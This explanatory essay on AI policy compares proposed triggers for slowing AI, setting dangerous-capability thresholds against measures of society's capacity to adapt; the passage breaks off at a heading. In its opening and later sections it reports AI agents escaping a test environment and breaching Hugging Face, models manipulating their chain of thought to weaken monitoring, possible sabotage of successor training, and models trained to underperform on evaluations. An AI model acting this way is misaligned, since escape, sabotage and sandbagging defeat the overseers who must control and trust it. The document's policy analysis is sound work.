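# What should trigger a slowdown of AI: dangerous capabilities or society's capacity to absorb them?

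## What is a trigger for slowing AI, and what are the two kinds?

A trigger is a condition, stated in advance, that should start a slowdown of AI once it is met. A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in how fast companies train, release or adopt more capable AI. Proposed triggers are of two kinds, one based on AI models and the other on society. The first kind is met when tests show that a model can do something dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. The second is met when workers, institutions or the public can no longer keep up with AI.

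The demand to slow AI used to come mostly from academics, sceptics and local campaigners. In 2026 it spread to the companies that build the technology. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A week later employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and a few smaller firms published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web counted 1,134 signers on the first day (*1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and the blogger Simon Willison later put the number at 1,324.

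*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by another blogger, thezvi, reproduces the statement in full. The signers wrote that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research. They worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building its more capable successors, perhaps faster than people can understand or control the results. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

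Some of them soon went further. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called for slower gains in capability.

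Slowing down "when needed" is easy to agree on because it leaves open what counts as needed. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, called the statement's language "slightly vague". thezvi thought the vagueness was deliberate and useful because people could sign without agreeing on which risk mattered or whether the time had come. The 70 public comments from the statement's site, which akrolsmir (2026) copied in *Pacing the Frontier*, differ on both points. Dawn Song of Meta wanted rigorous measurements of risk and warned against "arbitrary thresholds". Francesca Surraco of Anthropic included labour markets and democratic institutions among the things at risk. Stephanie Chan of Google wanted states and societies to have time to adapt. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous, while David Clyde of OpenAI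 feared every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future.

Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group outside the companies, argued in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that AI research and development should pause as soon as possible. The essay Lifland was answering, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable and proposes speed limits instead. A promise to slow "when needed" cannot settle this disagreement, since Lifland thinks the condition for slowing is already met.

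### The five parts of a trigger

To turn such a promise into a rule, someone has to choose an indicator to watch and the level at which the trigger fires, and someone has to measure the indicator. The rule also has to state what slows when the trigger fires and what must be true before the slowdown ends, which is called the release condition.

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes the best-developed model for such a trigger. (Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 and discloses being married to Anthropic's president.) In an if-then commitment, a developer agrees that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and that it will delay release or further development if necessary. Karnofsky calls X a tripwire. The broader term is capability threshold, which means a level of ability in a model, or a technical stand-in for it, that sets off a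 required response. The developer has to slow down only if the safeguards aren't ready when a model crosses the threshold.

The table fills in the five parts for two invented triggers. The first draws on Karnofsky's example of someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. With a model's help, this person would have a better than 10 per cent chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction.

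| Part | Invented capability trigger | Invented labour-market trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | How many of 40 novices, with the model as adviser, finish a harmless laboratory task as hard as making a biological weapon | Employment of people under 26 in the occupations where AI can do most of the tasks, compared with people of the same age in other occupations |
| Level | 2 of the 40 | The gap widens by 5 percentage points within a year |
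| Who measures | A government testing institute, before release | The national statistics office, every quarter, from payroll records |
| What slows | The developer holds the model back and stops training stronger ones | Employers with more than 500 staff stop handing further tasks in those occupations to AI |
| Release condition | Outside testers try for 60 days and get no weapons help from the model, and auditors judge that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it | The gap holds steady for two quarters, and four in five of the people who lost jobs have new ones at similar pay |

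Two successes in 40 is 5 per cent, half of Karnofsky's figure. That margin is a safety buffer, so the trigger fires when the dangerous ability is near but not yet clearly present.

The release conditions differ more than the indicators do. A developer can end the capability slowdown by building better safeguards, but no employer can end the labour-market slowdown in the same way, because the gap also depends on interest rates, the rest of the economy and what young people choose to study. The gap can even close for a bad reason, if jobs in the other occupations disappear too.

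Some proposals specify little except the condition for ending a slowdown. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, published a statement that had over 50,000 signatories when AI Safety Newsletter reported on it. The signatories wanted a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. No indicator has to change for this slowdown to begin, but both the technology and the public have to be ready before it ends.

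Ending a slowdown may be harder to organise than starting one. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes "red-lighting", which means simply halting development, from "green-lighting", which means approving further steps once they are safe enough. An international body that approves further steps has to judge how safe each country's systems are, and Carlsmith doubts that it could do so unless countries shared algorithms they would rather keep secret.

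### Training, release and adoption

Slowing AI can mean slowing its training, its release or its adoption. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces the path from an AI system to the damage it causes. A developer builds a capability, users gain access to it, somebody uses it harmfully or carelessly, and a first harm follows, then wider damage. In the paper's example, a criminal uses a new model to write convincing fake emails, gets into an arms manufacturer's computers, and sells the contents to a hostile state. Slowing training acts on the first step and slowing release on the second. Slowing adoption acts on the third, by limiting how quickly firms, schools or agencies start using a model once they can get it.

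OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause training in 2026, Axios reported. Companies have slowed releases more often than training. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public over safety concerns, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Later, according to Nolan, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 because of government officials' findings.

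These acts do not substitute for one another. A company that holds a model back from the public can still use it to write code and run experiments for the next model, so a delay in release does little against recursive self-improvement. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI made this point in comments that akrolsmir copied, where he said that rules for public models alone might "slow access without slowing the frontier". The delay can also cause trouble later, because the public eventually meets several steps of progress at once. Carlsmith lists such an "overhang" among the ways restraint could backfire. A halt in training, by contrast, does nothing this year for an office worker whose employer is installing a model already on sale.

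This is why the two kinds of trigger tend to apply to different activities. Capability thresholds usually govern training and release, when a developer can still keep a dangerous ability out of circulation. Concerns about jobs or schools are more naturally reasons to slow adoption, but social concerns can also be a reason to slow development. Axios reported that Altman has spoken of pacing AI development to give "enough time for society to harden".

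### Why watch the model, and why watch society

The case for capability triggers starts from harms that leave no room for a second try. If the first sign of trouble is an epidemic, a rule that waits for signs of trouble is useless, and only the model can be measured in advance. This is the reason for dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. In a second paper, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) set out four criteria for choosing which abilities to test for. The ability must have a plausible route to the harm. The potential damage must be enormous, with at least a real possibility of more than $100 billion or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion. The safeguards must be hard to build, because easy ones need no elaborate commitment. The ability should also be one that might arrive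 fairly soon.

This leaves out how society might respond. Karnofsky argues that if a model were very good at fraud, early cases would push banks to spend more on detection, perhaps using the same AI, before the losses grew too large. In the earlier paper, Karnofsky concedes that if-then commitments suit preventable catastrophes but work poorly for harms that build up through many small incidents. For those harms, it may be better to notice and react.

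That concession leads to the second kind of trigger, the absorption indicator, which measures how well workers, institutions or the public are coping with AI. Harm, on this view, depends on how fast society can adjust as well as on what the model can do. Bernardi and colleagues point to pedestrian deaths in Britain, which fell partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns, even though cars stayed on the road. Society can adapt to AI in similar ways. Staff can learn to spot fake emails, and governments can compensate people who lose their jobs. Bernardi and colleagues add that holding capabilities back gets harder with time. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. A slowdown only delays most capabilities, and society will eventually have to live with them.

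In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) turn this into measurable indicators of a society's vulnerability, its capacity to cope with a shock, and its capacity to adapt over the longer run. For biological attacks, the indicators include population health, stockpiles of medical countermeasures, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

Both papers are about strengthening society, but neither proposes a trigger for slowing AI. Arguing from them for a slowdown requires a further claim, that society can adjust only so fast and AI can move faster. Someone could accept everything in both papers and still deny that claim.

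The two kinds of trigger also overlap. Karnofsky grants that tight control over materials such as synthetic DNA could make a weapon infeasible even for someone with expert advice. A capability threshold therefore depends on assumptions about the society around the model, and it becomes too strict if such controls improve or too lax if they lapse.

### Four tests for a trigger

A trigger is measurable if different people measuring it would agree on the result, and if that result tracks what matters. Both kinds of trigger have trouble meeting this standard. Karnofsky noted in 2024 that most evaluations set tasks much easier than the dangerous one, so it is reassuring when a model fails, but passing proves little about whether it could do the dangerous task. When Gandhi and colleagues applied their framework to Australia, they found plenty of figures but no baseline for how much resilience is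 enough.

A measurable trigger can still be easy to manipulate. Manipulability is the degree to which people with a stake in the reading can change it without changing what it is meant to measure. In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once they are used for control. The popular form of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. A developer could train a model to do badly on the 40-novice task while leaving its other knowledge of biology intact. An employer could keep young staff on the payroll at ten hours a week. People who want a slowdown have the opposite incentive, since they gain from an alarming number.

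Lag is the delay between a change in the world and a reading that reflects it. It reduces lead time, which is the time between when a slowdown takes effect and when the harm would occur. Employment figures lag because the statistics office counts job losses after they happen. The invented capability trial is also slow. If the novices get the six months that Karnofsky allows a would-be attacker, the developer may have trained a successor model before the result is in.

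The last test, legitimacy, is whether the people harmed by slowing, or by not slowing, have reason to accept who set the condition and how. A sound rule can fail this test. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the US government planned to share its method for vetting new models only with a select group of companies. Outsiders then could not tell whether a threshold was good or merely convenient.

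Even a trigger that does well on all four will sometimes be wrong. It can fire when no slowdown is needed (a false alarm) or fail to fire when one is (a miss). Suppose a trigger fires when at least two of the 40 novices in a trial complete the task with a model's help. If the model would carry one novice in ten through the task, fewer than two will succeed in about 8 per cent of trials, and the trigger will miss. If the true rate is one in a hundred, and everyone regards that as tolerable, two or more will succeed by luck in about 6 per cent of trials, causing a false alarm. Raising the threshold to four successes cuts false alarms to under 0.1 per cent but raises misses to 42 per cent. With 40 novices, any change to the threshold that reduces one error increases the other. A larger trial would reduce both but cost more.

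Whether a missed warning or a false alarm is worse depends on the harm. A missed weapons capability could lead to an attack that nobody can undo, which is a reason to set the trigger low and tolerate some false alarms, even though each one may idle a laboratory for months. Missing a warning in one quarter's employment data usually does less harm, because another reading comes three months later and a government can still pay compensation or fund retraining. Some of the harm is still permanent, since someone shut out of a first job for a year cannot get that year back.

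## Which proposals slow AI when models reach dangerous capabilities?

Capability triggers began as promises that AI companies made about their own models. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then commitments, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

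A promise like this stops one company but not its rivals. In the same month, Alaga and Schuett (2023) proposed in *Coordinated Pausing* that if a model failed a set of evaluations by showing dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause certain research and development. Other developers would hear of the result and pause related work too. They would resume only after someone had studied the capability, precautions were in place and the work met set safety thresholds. The frameworks that companies later published had no such mechanism, and each bound only the company that wrote it.

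By December 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had fairly detailed frameworks but had explained little about how they chose their thresholds. Karnofsky tried to supply the reasoning and proposed six tripwires. Two concern chemical and biological weapons: advising a non-expert on making and releasing one, and helping a moderately funded state programme deploy far more damaging ones. Two concern hacking: greatly strengthening such a state's cyber operations, and greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws. The fifth is the ability to make persuasion dramatically cheaper, which could be measured in votes changed per dollar. The sixth is the ability to automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. Karnofsky chose AI research partly as an early warning for other kinds of research that AI might one day do alone.

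Karnofsky also thought the companies had worded their thresholds too loosely. In 2024 OpenAI's threshold referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with a weapon and Google's to "significantly enabling a non-expert", and two honest testers could interpret either phrase differently. He proposed attaching a "limit eval" to each tripwire, meaning the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within about a year. The invented trial with 40 novices is one such test for the first tripwire. A model that passed might still be unable to cause a real catastrophe, but no practical test would be left to show it. Karnofsky thought developers should then assume the danger was probably real and adopt the safeguards.

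### Safeguards or a halt

Anthropic no longer promises to pause regardless of what its rivals do. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since 8 July separates what the company plans to do whatever others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet. The argument is much stronger against a lone pause than against a joint one, so Anthropic has made a second set of commitments, under which it aims to follow the recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

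The table has four thresholds. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It crosses the second if it can replace the scarce experts (Anthropic suggests there may be hundreds) whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of that kind. Anthropic plans to respond to both with safeguards, including filters that block dangerous requests, controls on who can bypass the filters, and security against theft of the model.

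The third threshold depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. AI systems cross it when people rely on them heavily and give them wide access to sensitive assets, and when the systems could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic thinks this applies first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successor. A company could presumably get back below this threshold by taking away the model's access, without changing the model itself. The fourth threshold is the automation of research. Hacking has no row of its own, although it accounts for two of Karnofsky's six tripwires.

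In this table, Anthropic responds to each threshold with safeguards, monitoring and published reports rather than a halt. Under the stricter industry-wide column, a developer whose model crosses a threshold "should make a strong argument" that the harm in question has not become significantly more likely or, for the third threshold, that its systems will not carry out the sabotage. Anthropic admits that developers may differ widely on what counts as a good argument, and would like outside bodies to decide. It also writes that it cannot yet be very specific about which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The thresholds are therefore still verbal descriptions, and applying them requires judgement.

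OpenAI has committed to halting development at its highest capability thresholds. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* set "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. At High, OpenAI had to have safeguards in place before releasing the model. At Critical, it also needed safeguards during development, and it had to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. OpenAI could therefore decide for itself when to end the halt. It also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

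Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model that reached what the company calls a critical capability level could be released only after an internal review found the remaining risk acceptable. For thresholds on automated AI research, the company extended such reviews to large-scale use of the model by its own staff, which a delay in public release would not prevent.

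### How fast is too fast?

Thresholds for automated AI research differ from the others because the danger is indirect. A model that can do AI research could bring about other dangerous capabilities before anyone is prepared for them. Developers can check for this danger by testing whether a model can do researchers' work or by measuring whether AI progress has sped up.

Anthropic will treat its fourth threshold as met in either of two cases. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is that AI capabilities are advancing, or Anthropic expects them to advance, at double the earlier rate, and automation is a plausible cause. The earlier rate is the fastest Anthropic saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research.

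Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding condition. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which together is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing. At double the rate, one year would bring two years of progress, or an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this, since twice the effort may not bring twice the progress.

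*How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), which the research organisation Forethought labelled a rough note, proposes a danger threshold based on software progress alone. Software progress means getting more ability out of the same computing power, for example through better algorithms, data or prompts. The threshold is reached when AI makes a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. If the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability used to halve every twelve months, it would then halve every four. After a year, training such a model would take an eighth of the computing power.

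Forethought wants companies to pause before that point, when the pace of their software progress doubles, unless they already have protective measures in place. Each company would measure its progress every two months, and the warning would come when it had made three years' worth of progress in 18 months or less, plausibly because of AI. At the old rate of one halving a year, three years' progress is an eightfold fall in training requirements. The long window keeps a lucky half-year from triggering the warning. If AI is very likely the cause, luck is less of a concern, and Forethought would accept one year's progress in six months.

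Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the overall pace of progress, including growth in computing power, while Forethought's warning applies to a doubling of software progress alone. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold a year, for a combined ninefold gain, so doubling the pace means an 81-fold gain in one year. Suppose computing power keeps growing threefold a year and only software speeds up. If software progress doubles, algorithms improve ninefold in a year and the total gain is 27-fold, which triggers Forethought's warning but is well short of Anthropic's threshold. Reaching 81-fold would require algorithms to improve 27-fold, which is three years' software progress in one, and Forethought considers a tripling extremely dangerous. The baselines are not identical, so the comparison is approximate, but a company using Anthropic's measure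 would respond when software progress had roughly tripled, rather than when it doubled, as Forethought recommends.

OpenAI's Critical level came even later by this measure. Under the April 2025 framework, AI could reach that level in two ways. One was to produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. The other, which OpenAI described as the leading indicator, was to perform as a research agent better than any human scientist.

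A measure of speed fails if the acceleration is sudden, because there may be almost no time between the pace of progress doubling and tripling. Forethought adds a test of ability for that case. A company might give a model ten research tasks to do by itself and argue that a model unable to do five of them could not speed up progress much. The tasks can be easy at first, as long as any model capable of tripling the pace would pass. If a model passes, the company pauses and lets a few employees use it in a controlled trial to measure how much faster they work. If the company then decides to continue, it reconsiders that decision every month for six months.

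The protective measures that allow work to continue are demanding. They include security that would defeat a well-funded state, controls good enough to keep a misaligned AI from corrupting the training of its successors, and an outside organisation that must approve high-stakes decisions. Forethought also suggests that a company set itself a speed limit, which it could exceed if obeying it meant falling behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. Similar reasoning later led Anthropic to separate its own plans from its advice to the industry.

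Clymer, Duan and colleagues asked for less in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025). They wanted four safeguards once AI agents significantly automate or accelerate AI development. Developers should still understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained and tested. They should be able to detect AI agents that misuse the company's computers, for instance by starting a training run without permission. They should also quickly tell their governments about potentially catastrophic risks and protect their most important software from theft. A developer with all four safeguards could continue without pausing or slowing down, whereas Forethought's list includes outside approval for rapid advances.

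### From company promises to government powers

In June 2026 Amodei and Anthropic proposed turning some of these promises into law. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared advanced models to aircraft, which have to pass technical tests before they carry passengers. A qualified third party would test each model in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that presented unacceptable risks.

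The rules would cover few developers. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's summary of the accompanying legislative plan, limits them to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary steps of computer arithmetic. The developer must also earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. Performing 10²⁵ operations would take about 29 days on 10,000 chips that each manage 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing threshold determines who must take the tests, but crossing it does not slow anything by itself. It is useful for this purpose because developers know roughly how much computing they will need before they start.

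Amodei insisted that the power to block models should cover only those four risks, and that the law should guard against political favouritism. Mass unemployment would therefore not be a reason to block a model, even if it were certain to follow. Amodei thought serious job losses were possible, but proposed responding with better statistics, incentives for employers to keep staff, and income support.

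In September, Pachocki (2026) proposed limits on development rather than release. *An Alien Mind* called for "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. Pachocki did not say where the bars should be set, but said they should depend on how confident developers can be that a system is safe.

One of Pachocki's reasons concerns how well developers can supervise their models. OpenAI checks its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Its evaluations indicate that this method is becoming less reliable. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages and tool use, have become better at manipulating that reasoning, and can do more without writing any of it down. A developer might therefore need to slow down because it can no longer supervise its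 models as well, even if no test has found a new dangerous ability.

Pachocki also said that the strongest argument he saw for continuing quickly was that people will need powerful AI to defend themselves against other AI. For example, it could find and repair weaknesses in important computer systems before attackers exploit them. Any trigger that stops training also delays these defences. Pachocki accepted some delay, and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had shared safety standards.

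That same month, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the Hugging Face breach. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of agents that was more capable but no better aligned could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. Both reasons were based on observations of AI's speed and behaviour rather than on a threshold set in advance.

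Amodei's essay proposed a three-step plan. First, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, which Anthropic committed to do on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because some of these agreements are legally difficult. The third step was coordination with authoritarian states. Amodei thought a slowdown in 2023 would have been largely wasted because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He thought that an extra year or two now, before models reach critical levels, could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a slowdown can be triggered too early as well as too late.

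### A fixed wait

In a passage of the November sequel that Lifland quotes, Amodei proposes a more definite rule. No one should be allowed to use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models until a waiting period has passed, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei wants to prevent what the essay calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding, while still allowing the mundane help that AI already gives its developers.

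A fixed wait is attractive because it needs so little measurement. If training ends on 1 March, a 60-day wait ends on 30 April, and nobody has to establish whether the model could help to make a weapon. It is harder to decide whether the new model is significantly better than the last, and a company might try to avoid the rule by making many small improvements. It is also harder to see which models the company's researchers are using, so evaluators inside the company would have to check.

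The wait's simplicity is also a drawback, because it applies to harmless models as well as dangerous ones and ends on schedule even if the developer has learned nothing, unless the agency extends it. A ban on using a model for AI development also would not keep it from other customers. Amodei addresses that separately by proposing that the government have the power to block both commercial releases and internal training or use. This goes further than the June plan, which concerned deployment.

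Lifland estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and they rest on the generous assumptions that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, reach a similar figure for superintelligence. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent. Gould and Bostock explain that the delay is modest because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

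On these estimates, the wait falls well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Anthropic's own version is shorter still. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the company would wait 14 days and might lengthen the delay over time. Gould and Bostock estimate the effect of a 14-day wait at 37 days. Anthropic also postponed a pretraining run, the first stage of building a model, by six weeks. Because the company's research continued in the meantime, Lifland's median estimate is that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which is probably a slight underestimate.

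Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the industry to a car doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Amodei was offering to slow to 85, Häggström wrote, when the only safe course was to stop. The disagreement is over whether developers will recognise the danger before they reach it. Amodei expects them to learn a great deal from current models in the time gained. If they cannot tell how close the danger is, reaching it slightly later helps very little.

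### Bills in Congress and limits on computing power

Members of the US Congress have made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which had become law by 4 December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), in the AI policy publication Transformer, compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

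The proposals differ in how they would stop a model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a regulator's approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, so it is less clear what a model would have to do before the regulator blocked it. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm outsiders.

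The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three that Transformer describes as letting the government limit how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which would be too late if Amodei's September warning about the next 6 to 12 months was right. The separate Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced development without waiting for a test result.

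All of these bills leave a regulator to decide which models are dangerous. Lifland supports giving the government power to block models, but expects that disputes over its use will be unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature. Lifland therefore sees more promise in capping the computing power that companies may use for AI research. A cap does not require anyone to judge a particular model, and it slows the research between training runs, which delaying a single run barely affects.

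Some designs for international treaties put a cap on training instead. In one of them, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above a set number of FLOP and restrict dangerous AI research, while people kept access to current, safe applications. The parties would not trust one another, so they would track AI chips and verify what the chips were doing. The restrictions would last until AI development could proceed without catastrophic risks. (A treaty could also refer to pretraining loss, a score for how badly a model predicts unseen text, which is closer to ability than computing power is.)

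A fixed cap on training compute becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. At the threefold yearly gain in Anthropic's example, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁴ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁴ the year after. A cap that blocks a dangerous model now would permit it later, unless the parties lowered the cap or slowed research into more efficient training. That is a good reason for a treaty to cover research as well as training, although research is much harder to observe from outside than a data center.

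| Proposal | Indicator | Level | Response | Release condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaga and Schuett | Dangerous-capability evaluations | A model fails a set of them | Its developer and others pause related work | The work meets safety thresholds |
| Anthropic, on automated research | AI's ability to replace research staff, or the pace of progress | All researchers and engineers, or double the pace | Safeguards and published reports | None needed, as there is no automatic halt |
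| OpenAI (April 2025), on self-improvement | AI's research ability, or the time to build a new generation | Better than any human scientist, or a fifth of the 2024 time | Halt to development | OpenAI specifies adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Critical capability levels | Described in words | No release until a review | The company finds the risk acceptable |
| Forethought | Pace of software progress, or a test of research tasks | Double the 2020–23 pace, or a pass | Pause in development | Protective measures are in place |
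| Amodei, June | Outside tests in four risk areas | "Unacceptable risks" | Government blocks or reverses release | The model meets safety standards |
| Pachocki | Confidence in alignment and monitoring | Not specified | Limits on further scaling | Developers meet the safety bars |
| Amodei, November | Arrival of a new frontier model | Significantly more capable | No use in building successors | 60 to 90 days pass, or longer if an agency decides |
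| MONITOR Act | An advanced model is ready for release | Every such model | No release without approval | The regulator approves |
| Treaty cap | Computing power used in training | A set number of FLOP | No larger training runs | Development can proceed without catastrophic risks |

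## Which proposals slow AI when society cannot keep up?

Proposals to slow AI when society cannot keep up are much vaguer than those based on dangerous capabilities. Most specify what should slow, but few set a measurable threshold for slowing it. No published proposal appears to set a labour-market threshold, such as an unemployment rate, for slowing AI development. The closest is an Anthropic framework under which the government would slow the replacement of workers, and so the adoption of AI, at about 10 per cent unemployment.

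### Slowing development

In June 2026 OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist called for an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI developers (Altman and Pachocki, 2026, *Built for broad benefit*). They wrote that it should enable joint action, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that societal resilience, safety and alignment can keep pace. By resilience they mean the organisations, systems and people that help society withstand disruption by AI and recover from it. They compare these to the seatbelts, driving licences and crash tests that made cars safe enough for general use.

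OpenAI's reasons for slowing AI widened over seven months. In November 2025, its *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) raised the possibility of a field-wide slowdown, but only to study AI systems more carefully as they approached recursive self-improvement. OpenAI added society's readiness as a reason later, in the June plan and in Altman's podcast comment, reported by Axios, about giving society time to harden.

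This kind of readiness may have little to do with jobs. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* describes work on protective equipment, cleaner indoor air, medical countermeasures and computer security for organisations that cannot afford much of it. A society could have all of these and still have millions of people out of work.

A slowdown could be tied to this sort of resilience. Suppose AI finds 1,000 serious flaws a month in the software that hospitals and power companies use, and their staff can repair 600. The backlog grows by 400 a month, and a rule could slow the release of stronger models until it stops growing. Altman and Pachocki don't specify an indicator, a level that would trigger a slowdown, or a condition for ending it. They also plan to automate AI research, and expect AI systems to be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, which would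 give society more to keep up with.

A cap on the speed of progress would address the problem more directly. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) considers how AI might develop beyond human level. Its authors, nearly all at Google DeepMind, think that as AI's social effects become more visible, regulating AI research and capping the rate of progress may ease the pressure on society to adapt. They list this among the things that could delay superintelligence, so it is closer to a forecast than a recommendation.

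Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year, or a thousandfold in three years. Under a hypothetical cap of threefold a year, the same growth would take a little more than six years. They do not suggest a rate, or a social condition for imposing or lifting a cap. They also report the opposing view that a cap would delay advances in medicine, climate science and productivity, and that this could destabilise societies too. They suspect that economic and military competition between countries might override a slowdown in any case.

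A blog essay by felipecalerof, *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, describes the means of slowing AI in more detail. If harm would come suddenly, as in a catastrophe, the government would cap the computing power that each company uses for research. If harm would grow gradually, as it might when society struggles to adapt, the government would tax that computing power at a rising rate. A tax lets the most valuable research continue and raises money for adaptation, but it slows research less as companies become willing to pay more.

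For job loss, felipecalerof would instead tax the use of AI, with higher rates for more capable models. This assumes that capable models replace workers while weaker ones mostly help them, which may be wrong, so the government would look at the evidence first. It would charge a flat rate if job losses follow the amount of AI use rather than the ability of the models, and nothing if AI isn't replacing workers. The tax could not go very high, because companies would switch to open-weight models, which they can download and run themselves. The essay lists the unemployment rate among the things to monitor and suggests circuit-breakers that trip automatically at set thresholds, but doesn't specify them.

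### Slowing adoption

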